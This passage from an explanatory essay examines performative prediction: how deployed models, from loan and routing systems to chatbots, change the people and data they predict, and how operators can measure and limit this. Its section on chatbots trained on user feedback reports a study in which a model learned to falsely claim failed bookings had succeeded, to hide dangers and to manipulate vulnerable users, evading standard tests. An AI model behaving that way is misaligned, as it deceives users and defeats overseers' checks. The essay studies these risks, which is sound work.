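In their main example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob gives the first exposure −100 points, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who gives each later one +100. After three exposures, the system's total is +100 points. Whether it should expose him depends on which judgement counts, Bob's before the change or his after it.

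| Judgement that the system maximises | Best action in the example |
|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Convert him, if there are at least three rounds |
| Bob's at the end | Convert him, even if there is only one round |
| Bob's at the start | Leave him alone, or keep him a conspiracy theorist if he began as one |
| Any, provided that both versions of Bob prefer the result to inaction | Do nothing |

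Carroll and colleagues compare recommenders trained by reinforcement learning to the first row, because users react to each item as they see it. They compare standard training on human feedback to the second row, because people judge a response after reading it. They examine eight possible objectives and find that each either risks unwanted influence or can make the system too cautious to be useful.

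Changing how far ahead the system looks doesn't solve the problem in every case. A short horizon protects Bob, because the first exposure loses more than it gains. But it also encourages clickbait, which gets a click now and later erodes users' trust in the service.

### Chatbots trained on user feedback

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a language model would find such strategies by itself. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to be safe, and had other language models play users who gave a thumbs up or down. After each round of conversations, they trained the model on these ratings.

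In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip and the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The simulation assumed that users who tried it would enjoy it and then rate the chatbot more highly, so the chatbot learned to leave out the dangers.

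Even when only 2 per cent of users in therapy-style conversations rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their background and gave them that encouragement, while giving other users suitable advice. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity did not change.

Adding safety examples to the training data did little to stop this, even when they made up three-quarters of the data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better but sometimes produced subtler behaviour. For example, the booking chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings but began to talk users out of travelling.

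The experiment shows that this kind of training can find manipulative strategies when ratings reward them. It doesn't show how often real users' ratings reward them, because all the users were simulated and followed instructions the researchers wrote. Training over conversations of up to ten steps was also unstable, so it produced no more manipulation than training over conversations of one or two steps.

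Studies suggest that real users do reward a milder behaviour, sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of the truth. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50 per cent more than people did, and that users trusted sycophantic models more. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites evidence that users also rate sycophantic answers as better and are more willing to return to models that give them. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that models affirmed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took in 48 per cent of cases, and that the preference data used in training reward such behaviour.

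Sycophancy is weak evidence of steering, however, because a model that agrees with either side of a conflict is adapting its answer to the user. Steering would change the user into someone easier to satisfy. The chatbot that talked people out of travelling is closer to steering because it changed what they wanted from it. Williams and colleagues also note that it is unclear how much sycophancy comes from feedback training and how much from the text used in earlier training.

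### Can predictions move people?

The search and feed experiments showed that rankings change clicks and that a feed can shift opinions. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) tested explicit predictions, using a game based on Newcomb's paradox. In the usual version, a player can take a closed box alone or take it along with an open box containing a small sum. The closed box holds a large sum only if a predictor expected the player to take it alone.

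When an AI predicted in every round that participants would take both boxes, more of them did so over time, and its accuracy rose although its predictions never changed. When it always predicted that they would take one box, its accuracy stayed about the same. The game may explain part of the difference, because under the usual rules a player gains by taking both boxes, whether they are sure the closed box is empty or sure it is full.

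A company that chose between models based on such rising accuracy would be selecting for influence over the outcomes they predict, even if nobody at the company intended it.

### Does pretraining carry the incentive?

A sceptic can reply that none of this applies to pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict a fixed collection of text. The next word in an old newspaper article is the same whatever the model predicts. Influencing the world can't lower the training loss, so training doesn't reinforce it.

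*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes a formal argument of this kind for a proposed system. The system's training depends only on a fixed data set and prior assumptions. Its deployed outputs never produce training signals, and developers never choose later versions based on what happened after deployment. The paper proves that such training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor if dangerous predictors are rare to begin with and training doesn't drift towards them.

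The loss in a single pretraining run does not reward a model for making the world more predictable. Later runs include text that earlier models have influenced, but this alone resembles ordinary retraining, since each new model fits the text it receives and is not rewarded for how that text came about. Developers can reintroduce the incentive by choosing among models according to how accurate or popular they were after release. This selection is probably weak if a developer compares a few models a year, and stronger if it tests hundreds of variants on separate groups of users.

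Most chatbots are further trained on human ratings, which reward an answer for its effect on the rater. Bengio and colleagues exclude such training from their proposal. They also think that ordinary pretraining may teach a model to imitate human drives, because people wrote the text it learns from. A model could then manipulate readers as a human author might, without any tendency to make them more predictable.

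*Joint Scoring Rules* suggests a harder objection. A model trained only on historical data might still choose self-fulfilling forecasts once it is deployed in a situation its training never covered, where it knows it can influence events. Bengio and colleagues' proof covers harms that require many coordinated errors. But if a forecast of either 10 or 50 per cent would come true once announced, choosing 10 per cent is not an error, and historical data can't settle which to announce.

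Researchers could test for this tendency by giving a pretrained model descriptions of many events where whichever of two forecasts it made would come true. A model that gives most events a low probability would choose 10 per cent over 50, but also 50 over 90. One that favours predictable outcomes would choose 10 over 50 and 90 over 50, whether or not people would welcome the result. Repeating the test after training on human ratings would show whether that stage had created or strengthened the preference.

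## How can a feedback loop be detected and limited?

Testing a model before release can show which forecasts it tends to make, but not how people will respond to them. Once the model is in use, its operator can observe the outcomes, but records from a single model can usually be explained in several ways.

In the coin example, half the gap between the two groups' repayment rates is μ + εθ. A bank that has only ever used the stable model, θ = 0.25, finds a half-gap of 0.25, so μ + 0.25ε = 0.25. The true values of μ and ε are both 0.2, but the records would look the same if μ were 0.25 and ε were zero (the forecasts had no effect) or if μ were zero and ε were 1 (the forecasts created the whole gap). More loans made under the same θ wouldn't distinguish these cases.

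Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) prove in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* that if a model always gives the same prediction to people with the same features, nobody can separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of the features without further assumptions.

A second deployment helps if nothing else changes. If the bank switches to θ = 0.20 and the half-gap falls to 0.24, the two equations give the right values for μ and ε. But if a recession also moves the half-gap by 0.01 between the two deployments, the bank's estimate of ε would be 0 or 0.4, depending on the direction. Two deployments also can't show whether the response is linear, so the rest of D(θ) remains a guess.

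### Measuring the effect of predictions

An operator should start by logging every prediction along with the person's features and eventual outcome. This takes little effort, and most of the methods below depend on these records, but Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that benchmark data sets rarely include them.

The simplest test compares people exposed to the model with people who are not. Suppose a lender introduces a model at some of its branches, and defaults there rise from 10 to 13 per cent, while defaults at the other branches rise from 10 to 12. Something other than the model probably accounts for two of the three points. The comparison fails if the lender chose branches where business was already changing, or if the model affects people outside the exposed group. A routing service that gives predictions to half the drivers in a city changes the traffic for all of them, so both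 halves may have equally long trips even if the predictions have a large effect.

Choosing the branches at random solves the first problem. Randomising whole cities reduces the second, but a company may have too few cities for a precise estimate.

An operator can also randomise individual predictions. Suppose the bank gives some applicants in the favoured group the forecast from θ = 0.20 and others the forecast from θ = 0.25. Their repayment rates differ by one percentage point, and the bank would need about 30,000 applicants in each arm for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the 5 per cent significance level. With θ = 0.1 and θ = 0.4, the difference is six points and about 800 applicants per arm are enough, but the bank then charges many people a rate it believes to be wrong. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues say that regulation currently keeps lenders from assigning rates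 at random. They point out that some organisations already add noise to predictions to protect privacy, which serves the same purpose. The results apply only to the range of predictions that the noise produces.

If randomising is unacceptable, a cutoff may provide a natural experiment, like the one in Wisconsin's schools. The method fails if people can alter the scores, as officials did in Colombia. It also measures the effect only near the cutoff. To apply the result to a pupil at much higher risk, the school must assume that the label would affect her in the same way.

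Without randomness or a cutoff, observational data can still be enough to detect a feedback loop if the deployed model is more complicated than the process it predicts. Suppose a borrower's risk rises in a straight line with debt and also rises with the bank's forecast, which is a curved function of debt. Any curve in the actual defaults must then come from the forecasts. But if risk itself curves with debt, the analysis will wrongly attribute that curve to the forecasts.

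Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested these ideas on American census records with simulated feedback. They trained a second model to predict outcomes from people's features and the first model's predictions, then tested it on data produced by a different first model. When the original predictions were an exact linear function of the features, the second model attributed the outcomes entirely to those predictions and did worse than a model that ignored them. When the researchers added even a little noise, rounded the predictions or used a more complicated first model, the second model did about as well as one trained on the new data. Errors still grew as the new first model differed more from the original, so the researchers recommend changing a deployed model gradually.

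These methods assume that predictions change only outcomes. They don't apply directly to borrowers who rearrange their finances to look safer, because the features change too.

### Deciding how much to do

Not every feedback loop needs the same response. Fybish and Susnjak propose a "Performative Strength vs. Impact Matrix" to help practitioners choose a suitable level of algorithmic or human intervention. It classifies a system by how strongly its predictions influence events and how severe the consequences are.

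The strength of a feedback loop alone is a poor guide to whether it is harmful, because a prediction that prompts helpful care may influence outcomes as much as one that leads doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment. Operators also can't rank systems simply by how much their error rises after deployment, since error can rise when a model helps patients and fall when it harms them.

### Planning for the response

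An operator who can describe how people will react to a model can choose one that accounts for their reactions. Kehrenberg and colleagues observe that if the description is good enough to simulate the population, the operator can retrain against the simulation as often as it likes before releasing a model.

The method of Cyffers and colleagues needs less information than a full simulation. In their classification model, applicants in the unfavoured class shift their features by an amount that depends on the classifier, but their true class doesn't change. The operator must know how the features shift, but not the distribution of applicants. If the shift is linear and makes classification harder as the classifier improves, they prove that under certain conditions the performative risk is bowl-shaped, however strongly applicants react, so small steps downhill lead to the optimum. Because the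 true classes are fixed, the result covers applicants who fake a sign of creditworthiness but not those who become creditworthy.

A wrong description of the response to a deployed model can still be worth using, even though it leaves an error that more data can't remove. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report a comparison by Lin and Zrnic (2024) between using such a description and exploring without one. Halving the part of the error that comes from limited data takes about four times as much data with the description, but could take about 2,000 times as much without one when there are ten parameters.

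Exploration can, however, rule out some models without deploying them. Jagadeesan and others (2022) use the data from each deployment to set limits on the performative risk of models nobody has deployed. In the coin example, suppose θ can lie anywhere between 0 and 1 and the bank knows that ε is 0.2. One deployment at θ = 0.25 rules out every model above 0.65, because those models would lose more in fit than they could gain by moving the data. This requires a reliable limit on ε, which the bank can't get from that one deployment.

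If predictions change people's outcomes but not their features, an operator can estimate this response once and reuse the estimate for many later goals. Kim and Perdomo (2023) call such an estimate a performative omnipredictor. It predicts a person's outcome from her features and the prediction she receives, well enough to identify the best model for any loss in a given class. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report Kim and Perdomo's finding that if the losses and candidate models are simple enough, a simple omnipredictor exists however complicated the true response is.

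In the coin example, a bank that has learned μ and ε can work out that θ = 0.33 gives the most accurate forecasts and a repayment gap of 53 percentage points, while θ = 0 gives a gap of 40. It can then change its goal from accuracy to a smaller gap without a new experiment. The method assumes that the original data came from randomised predictions, so the bank still has to run that experiment once.

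### Penalising changes in preferences

A recommender's operator may want accurate predictions without a large change in what users like. It can add a penalty to the loss and minimise

L(θ) + λ · dist(u<sub>θ</sub>, u<sub>0</sub>),

where u<sub>θ</sub> is the preferences users would have under recommender θ, u<sub>0</sub> is the preferences they would have under some reference system, and λ sets the price of a change.

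Suppose recommender A has a loss of 0.20 and raises the share of jazz in a listener's free choices from 20 to 40 per cent. Recommender B has a loss of 0.22 and raises it to 25 per cent. With no penalty, the service picks A. With a penalty weight λ of 0.2, A scores 0.24 and B scores 0.23, so the service picks B.

The operator must estimate both sets of preferences, and clicks are a poor basis for these estimates because the ranking influences them. Data from randomly ordered lists is better, but collecting it gives some users worse recommendations. Choosing the reference is harder still. If the reference is the listener's present taste, the penalty also discourages recommending music she would have been glad to discover. If it is a chronological feed, the service treats that feed's influence as neutral, but on X the chronological feed included posts from accounts that the algorithm had led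 people to follow.

### Keeping data from before deployment

An operator should keep its records of the unaffected population because it can't recreate that population later. Rodemann and colleagues, who study the trade-off between changing a population and learning about it, give a formal reason. They derive an upper bound on how much worse a retrained model can perform on the original population than the best available model. Part of this bound shrinks as the sample grows, but another part depends on the share of the sample that reacted to earlier predictions, and doesn't shrink if that share stays the same. A job centre that helps a tenth of its clients therefore can't remove this second part by recording more clients.

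Repeated retraining can add to the uncertainty. The reaction term contains the factor 1 + q + q² + …, which gains one term for each round in which the sample reacts. The value q combines the data's sensitivity to the model with how far the best fit can move when the data change. After five rounds, the factor is about 1.9 if q is one half, 5 if q is 1, and 31 if q is 2.

These limits allow for the worst case, in which the sample is misleading. Rodemann and colleagues imagine a routing app tested in San Francisco, where drivers trust it and make its predictions come true. Drivers in the rest of the Bay Area then do the opposite. Such a complete reversal is unlikely among real drivers, which is one reason the limits are loose.

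Under the paper's assumptions, the model fitted before anyone reacted has the tightest guarantee, though later records remain useful for estimating how many people react. The guarantee doesn't cover changes unrelated to the model. For example, a lender that kept using records from before a recession would be well protected against its own influence, but those records would describe current borrowers poorly.

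### When the people in the data act together

The people a system classifies can also limit or redirect it. Hardt and others (2023) study a group that makes up a share α of the training data. Its members add the same unobtrusive signal to their records, such as a hidden watermark in a video, and attach the label they want the platform to learn. The group succeeds when the platform's model gives that label to a record with the signal. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present the result, the probability of success is at least

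S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) ξ,

where ξ is the share of ordinary records that already carry such a signal. The platform's best model follows the group wherever the planted records outnumber the ordinary ones, so a rare signal needs few participants. Solving the inequality for α gives a share that is always enough.

| Ordinary records with the signal | Enough for 50% success | Enough for 90% success | Enough for 99% success |
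|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.02% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.2% | 1% | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 2% | 9% | 50% |

A weaker version of the result holds even if participants don't control the labels. Their gain depends on the platform's influence. A 90 per cent chance of promotion by the platform is worth $90 a month if promotion adds $100 a month to a video's revenue, but only 90 cents if it adds $1.

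The theorem doesn't cover how thousands of people agree on a signal and keep using it, or what happens if the platform filters it out. The method also works equally well for a group that wants fairer treatment and one that wants to promote junk. In either case, the signal becomes evidence of group membership and doesn't indicate the video's quality.

### Should institutions look for an equilibrium at all?

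De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, think that research on performative prediction has the wrong aim. Drawing on fifteen years of applied work in government, they argue that a model, its operators and the population keep changing one another, so which model is best changes while an institution is looking for it. They recommend "continuous institutional engagement, not equilibrium-seeking". They say an institution should keep revising its model and checking whether it has better effects than current practice. People with a stake in the decision should choose which effects count. In one of their examples, the developers of a system for reducing pretrial incarceration compared it with the courts' existing rule for setting priorities, and judged it a success because it produced a smaller and more equitable population in custody.

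The objection is strong against treating a stable model as finished. The basic theory assumes that the same model always produces the same data, but courts, laws and populations also change for reasons unrelated to the model.

But constant revision can make things worse, as in Miller and colleagues' example and the trip example with strong feedback. Researchers found these failures by studying the equilibrium, and an institution can use the same analysis to check its revisions even if it never expects to reach equilibrium.

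De Unánue and Sobrino would avoid some of this by judging models on their effects after deployment. This requires knowing what the old practice would have achieved over the same period, which an institution can't observe once the new model has replaced that practice everywhere. A bank should therefore keep some branches on the old practice for comparison, even after retraining has stopped changing its model.

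## What follows for AI systems that reach a large part of humanity?

The developer of a chatbot used around the world has no comparison group like a bank branch that keeps to the old practice, because even people who never open the chatbot read what its users write.

ChatGPT has the largest published audience. At OpenAI's developer conference in September 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that 1.2 billion people used ChatGPT every week, according to Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026). That is about one person in seven. In early December, the company reported more than 1.2 billion weekly users and over 100 million paying users, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). The audience has grown twelvefold in three years, from 100 million in November 2023, based on OpenAI's earlier figures listed in IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT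 AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026).

When ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users, OpenAI claimed that people spent four times as long in it as in all other AI apps combined, or 80 per cent of the total. OpenAI also claimed that people spent four times as long in it as in the next largest app alone, so at least one of the two figures must be rough. Neither the time figures nor the user counts measure influence. Someone who asks for a recipe once a week and someone who discusses politics with ChatGPT every night each count as one user.

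### Influence grows with reach

Retraining is guaranteed to settle only if ρ is below 1, and ρ rises with the sensitivity, ε. Because ε limits how far the whole population's data can move, it depends on how many people react and how strongly each one reacts.

In the trip example, suppose ε is 1.2 when every driver follows the service, so the swings grow. If only a fifth of drivers follow it, ε is 0.24 and the forecasts soon settle. The service crosses the limit when about 83 per cent of drivers follow it, although the model is the same and no driver reacts more strongly than before. A company therefore can't assume that a model which was stable with a small audience will be stable with a large one.

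If chatbots behaved like this, twelvefold growth would raise ρ from 0.1 to 1.2, though the starting value of 0.1 is invented. The theorem doesn't directly cover the neural networks behind chatbots. A ρ above 1 also doesn't guarantee instability, particularly if developers keep older text in their training data.

### Fewer people to compare with

About seven billion people don't use ChatGPT in a given week, but they are an imperfect comparison group for measuring its influence. They differ from its users in age, income, language and internet access, and they may also pick up its influence second-hand. Suppose a chatbot changes how 4 per cent of its users phrase something, and 2 per cent of non-users copy them. Comparing the groups gives an effect of two percentage points, half the true effect on users. If non-users adopt the phrasing as often as users do, the comparison gives zero.

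The podcast study avoided this problem by comparing "delve" with unrelated words, which works only while the model leaves most other words alone.

A developer can still randomise which version of a model people get. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) recommend such experiments in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* and suggest that outside researchers use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers. Both methods compare one version with another, so they don't show how people would think without chatbots.

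A large audience helps researchers detect small effects. An effect of 0.1 percentage points would change the minds of 1.2 million people among 1.2 billion. A researcher would need about 3.9 million people in each arm of an experiment to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that effect on a yes-or-no question with evenly split answers. Both arms together would include less than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, but few academic studies could recruit that many people.

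### Several developers, one population

In multiplayer performative prediction, n developers each deploy a model, and developer i's data come from a distribution D<sup>i</sup>(θ<sup>1</sup>, …, θ<sup>n</sup>) that depends on all the models. Farina and Perdomo give the example of commute times, which depend on the routes that several navigation apps recommend. A set of models is stable if each model is the best fit to its own developer's data when all the models are deployed.

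Narang and others proved in 2023 that if every developer keeps retraining, the models settle when

√(ρ<sub>1</sub>² + … + ρ<sub>n</sub>²) < 1.

Here ρ<sub>i</sub> is developer i's version of ρ, based on how far that developer's data can move when any of the models changes. If every ρ<sub>i</sub> is 0.4, the condition holds with six developers but not with seven.

However, having more developers doesn't necessarily mean more influence. Suppose n navigation apps share a city's drivers equally and traffic responds to the average of their forecasts. Each developer's sensitivity is then ε/√n, and the left-hand side equals its value for one app with all the drivers.

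Retraining can also remove the differences between competitors. Suppose two such apps forecast 40 and 24 minutes for a trip that usually takes 30, and ε is 1.2. The average forecast is 32, so the trip takes 27.6 minutes. Both apps retrain on that trip and forecast 27.6 for the next one, so after one round they behave like a single app. As they keep retraining, the next two trips take 32.9 and 26.5 minutes, and the swings grow.

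Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe work by Li and others (2022) on developers who train a model together, each seeing and influencing only part of the population. In this setting, whether a stable point exists depends on the groups' average sensitivity to the model, so groups that react weakly can offset one that reacts strongly.

Farina and Perdomo's 2026 result on stable mixtures holds for any number of developers, however strongly people react. If every developer uses a no-regret algorithm, a random draw from the history of rounds is nearly stable for each of them. The proof is essentially the same as for a single developer.

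But the draw selects a round, and every developer has to return to the model it used in that round. Suppose two companies used cautious models in the same half of the rounds and bold ones in the other half. If each company draws separately, half the time one will be cautious and the other bold. They have never tried that combination, so the theorem doesn't cover the data it produces. The guarantee also covers only what one developer could gain by switching alone, so everyone's predictions might still improve if all the developers switched together.

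### When models make the same mistakes

In an algorithmic monoculture, many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar models, so their errors fall on the same people. Suppose five lenders each wrongly reject 10 per cent of creditworthy applicants. The table gives the share of creditworthy applicants whom all five reject.

| Lenders' errors | Rejected by all five |
|---|---|
| Independent | 1 in 100,000 |
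| Half from a shared flaw | 1 in 20 |
| Identical | 1 in 10 |

Each lender is equally accurate in all three cases, so auditing them one at a time would not reveal the problem. Retraining may not correct it either. When errors are independent, an applicant whom one lender wrongly rejects can almost always borrow from another, which then records her repayments. If all five reject her, no lender finds out that she would have repaid.

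Monoculture also makes second opinions less useful. Suppose two chatbots each answer 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, an answer they agree on is right 98.8 per cent of the time, but if they make the same errors, it is right only 90 per cent of the time.

Chatbots from different companies can acquire the same traits through shared training text. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives the example of "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and this text entered the training data of later models. Other companies' models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, now easily behave in a similar way when given a few lines of prompting. This shows that they have learned the same character, but not that they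 make the same mistakes without prompting.

Companies also make their models differ on purpose. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) mentions Chinese models that refuse politically sensitive questions and Grok, which xAI promotes as an "anti-woke" chatbot. Competition gives companies a reason to avoid their rivals' mistakes, but only if customers notice them, which is harder when every chatbot makes the same mistake.

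Shared categories have benefits. If all lenders mean the same thing by "default", they can compare records, and borrowers have only one rule to learn. A developer can also correct a flaw for everyone at once. But lenders can share a definition without sharing a model. Five lenders could all count a loan as in default once it is 90 days past due and still use five different models to predict defaults.

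### Can a population lock in a false belief?

Qiu and colleagues' lock-in hypothesis is that a loop between people and a single model will lead a population to converge on false beliefs that new evidence can hardly change. Their argument has five steps, which rest on different kinds of support.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| People adopt some words and opinions from AI systems | Measurements, mostly over short periods |
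| Developers train later models on what people then write | Common practice |
| Neither side allows for hearing its own views repeated back | A plausible assumption |
| If the loop is strong enough, old opinions outweigh new evidence | A theorem about a simplified population |
| The real loop is, or will be, strong enough | Extrapolation |

In the theorem, N − 1 people and an AI estimate an unknown number from noisy measurements. Each round, the AI combines people's estimates and reports the result to them. It multiplies people's reported confidence by a weight λ<sub>1</sub>, and they multiply the AI's confidence by λ<sub>2</sub>. They treat the result as independent evidence, although it contains their earlier estimates.

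1. Let Q be people's total confidence. The AI's answer carries λ<sub>1</sub>Q of it.
2. Each of the N − 1 people adds λ<sub>2</sub> times that amount to their own confidence. Together they add (N − 1)λ<sub>1</sub>λ<sub>2</sub>Q.
3. If (N − 1)λ<sub>1</sub>λ<sub>2</sub> is more than 1, the old confidence grows every time it goes round. New measurements arrive at a constant rate and soon count for almost nothing.

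Above that threshold, the shared estimate is certain to miss the true value, while at or below it the estimate converges to that value. With 100 people, weights just over 0.1 are enough for lock-in.

With 1.2 billion people, weights of 0.00003 would be enough for lock-in if nothing else changed. But Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to give each opinion less weight when it comes from a larger group. If the AI averages people's confidence instead of adding it up, λ<sub>1</sub> is 1/(N − 1), and the threshold becomes λ<sub>2</sub> = 1 for a population of any size. Lock-in would then require people to trust the AI more than themselves, so scale alone does not cause it.

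The theorem also doesn't show that the error would be large. If the AI has no measurements of its own and people's errors are independent, most of the errors cancel. The remaining error is at most about a tenth of one person's typical error with 100 people, and about one 35,000th with 1.2 billion. The worrying case is a mistake that most people share from the start, such as the belief that the sun goes round the earth. Averaging doesn't remove that mistake, and a strong loop could then outweigh the evidence against it. The theorem assumes unbiased measurements, so applying it to shared mistakes is a further extrapolation.

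Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, playing people with opinions from a Reddit debating forum. Another copy played an expert that summarised the group's opinions. On all four topics, the group converged near one end of the scale. But people might respond very differently, because the researchers assigned each copy a level of trust in the expert, no new evidence arrived, and the same model played both the group and the expert.

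For real data, Qiu and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. They measured how varied the concepts in users' messages were, focusing on morality, politics and religion. On their main measure, variety fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5-turbo users. The trend turned downwards at all three dates when a new version replaced an old one. Among the most active 1 per cent of users, updates reduced variety on all six measures, but only two of the reductions were statistically significant.

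These results are weak evidence for the loop. A new version may attract different questions because it is better at some tasks, regardless of its training data. Users can also write about fewer subjects without believing anything false. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early-stage and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred.

Other studies, such as those of recommender systems and the popularity of the word "delve", have had mixed results, and none of them tracked a belief from people into a model and back to people.

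Physical evidence can also correct false beliefs, as when a bridge built on a false theory falls down, but only if people give that evidence more weight than an opinion they have heard many times. The people in the theorem receive accurate but noisy evidence every round and can still lock in a false estimate. Fact-checking could help people give evidence more weight, as could models that learn from something other than human opinion.

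### Could institutions stop needing people?

Kulveit and colleagues make a broader argument, in which people lose influence although no AI system tries to seize power. Condensed, it runs as follows:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well. This is partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work and thought.
2. Competition will push companies and governments to replace that work and thought with AI.
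3. Institutions that need people less will have less reason to serve them.
4. Failures will spread, since companies can use wealth to influence politics and culture, and governments can use power to control both.
5. People could therefore permanently lose the ability to influence their future.

No part of this is a theorem. The first step rests on history, and the others extrapolate from present incentives.

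The third step would also change what familiar statistics mean. Economic growth is a sign of human welfare partly because people do most of the buying. Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at about 70 per cent of American GDP. Suppose output triples from 100 to 300, but consumer spending rises only from 70 to 80, and most of the rest pays for computers that serve other AI systems. The economy would have grown by 200 per cent while people bought only about 14 per cent more.

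Kulveit and colleagues cite "rentier states" as evidence that a government serves its citizens better when it needs them. These states live on income such as oil revenue, depend less on taxing their citizens, and tend to be less responsive to them. But other things besides dependence on taxes can keep a government responsive. Norway, for example, was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one.

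Labour's steady share of American GDP is limited evidence about whether AI will replace workers. The share has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century, through many waves of automation. However, Kulveit and colleagues describe a model in which wages rise at first and collapse only shortly before AI can do every task. A steady share today is compatible with both that model and no collapse.

Jedlička's main objection is that such scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that counteracts it. For example, English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike over AI in 2023. Many of the workers whom AI threatens are highly skilled, which may make them better at organising. He also expects the United States, the European Union and China to adopt AI differently, which makes a single worldwide outcome less likely.

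Resistance of this kind seems likely, but its success is much less certain. Jedlička accepts that the loom-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. A strike works because an employer needs the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that need to disappear. They also argue that AI could help governments predict and suppress unrest, and that military and economic rivalry will push countries to adopt AI even if their institutions differ. Limits on electricity and computer chips could slow adoption and give people more time to organise, but wouldn't remove the incentive to adopt AI.

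Governments could protect people from economic losses, for instance by taxing AI companies and distributing the money. Kulveit and colleagues reply that people would then depend on the state for their income, while the state no longer depended on their taxes. This is a reason to protect political rights alongside redistribution rather than to reject redistribution.

Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to measure human influence directly, for example by tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. That share could be informative as long as no rewards or penalties depend on it. If a government taxed companies according to it, companies could have a manager sign off on every decision the AI had made, and the reported share would fall without giving people any more control.
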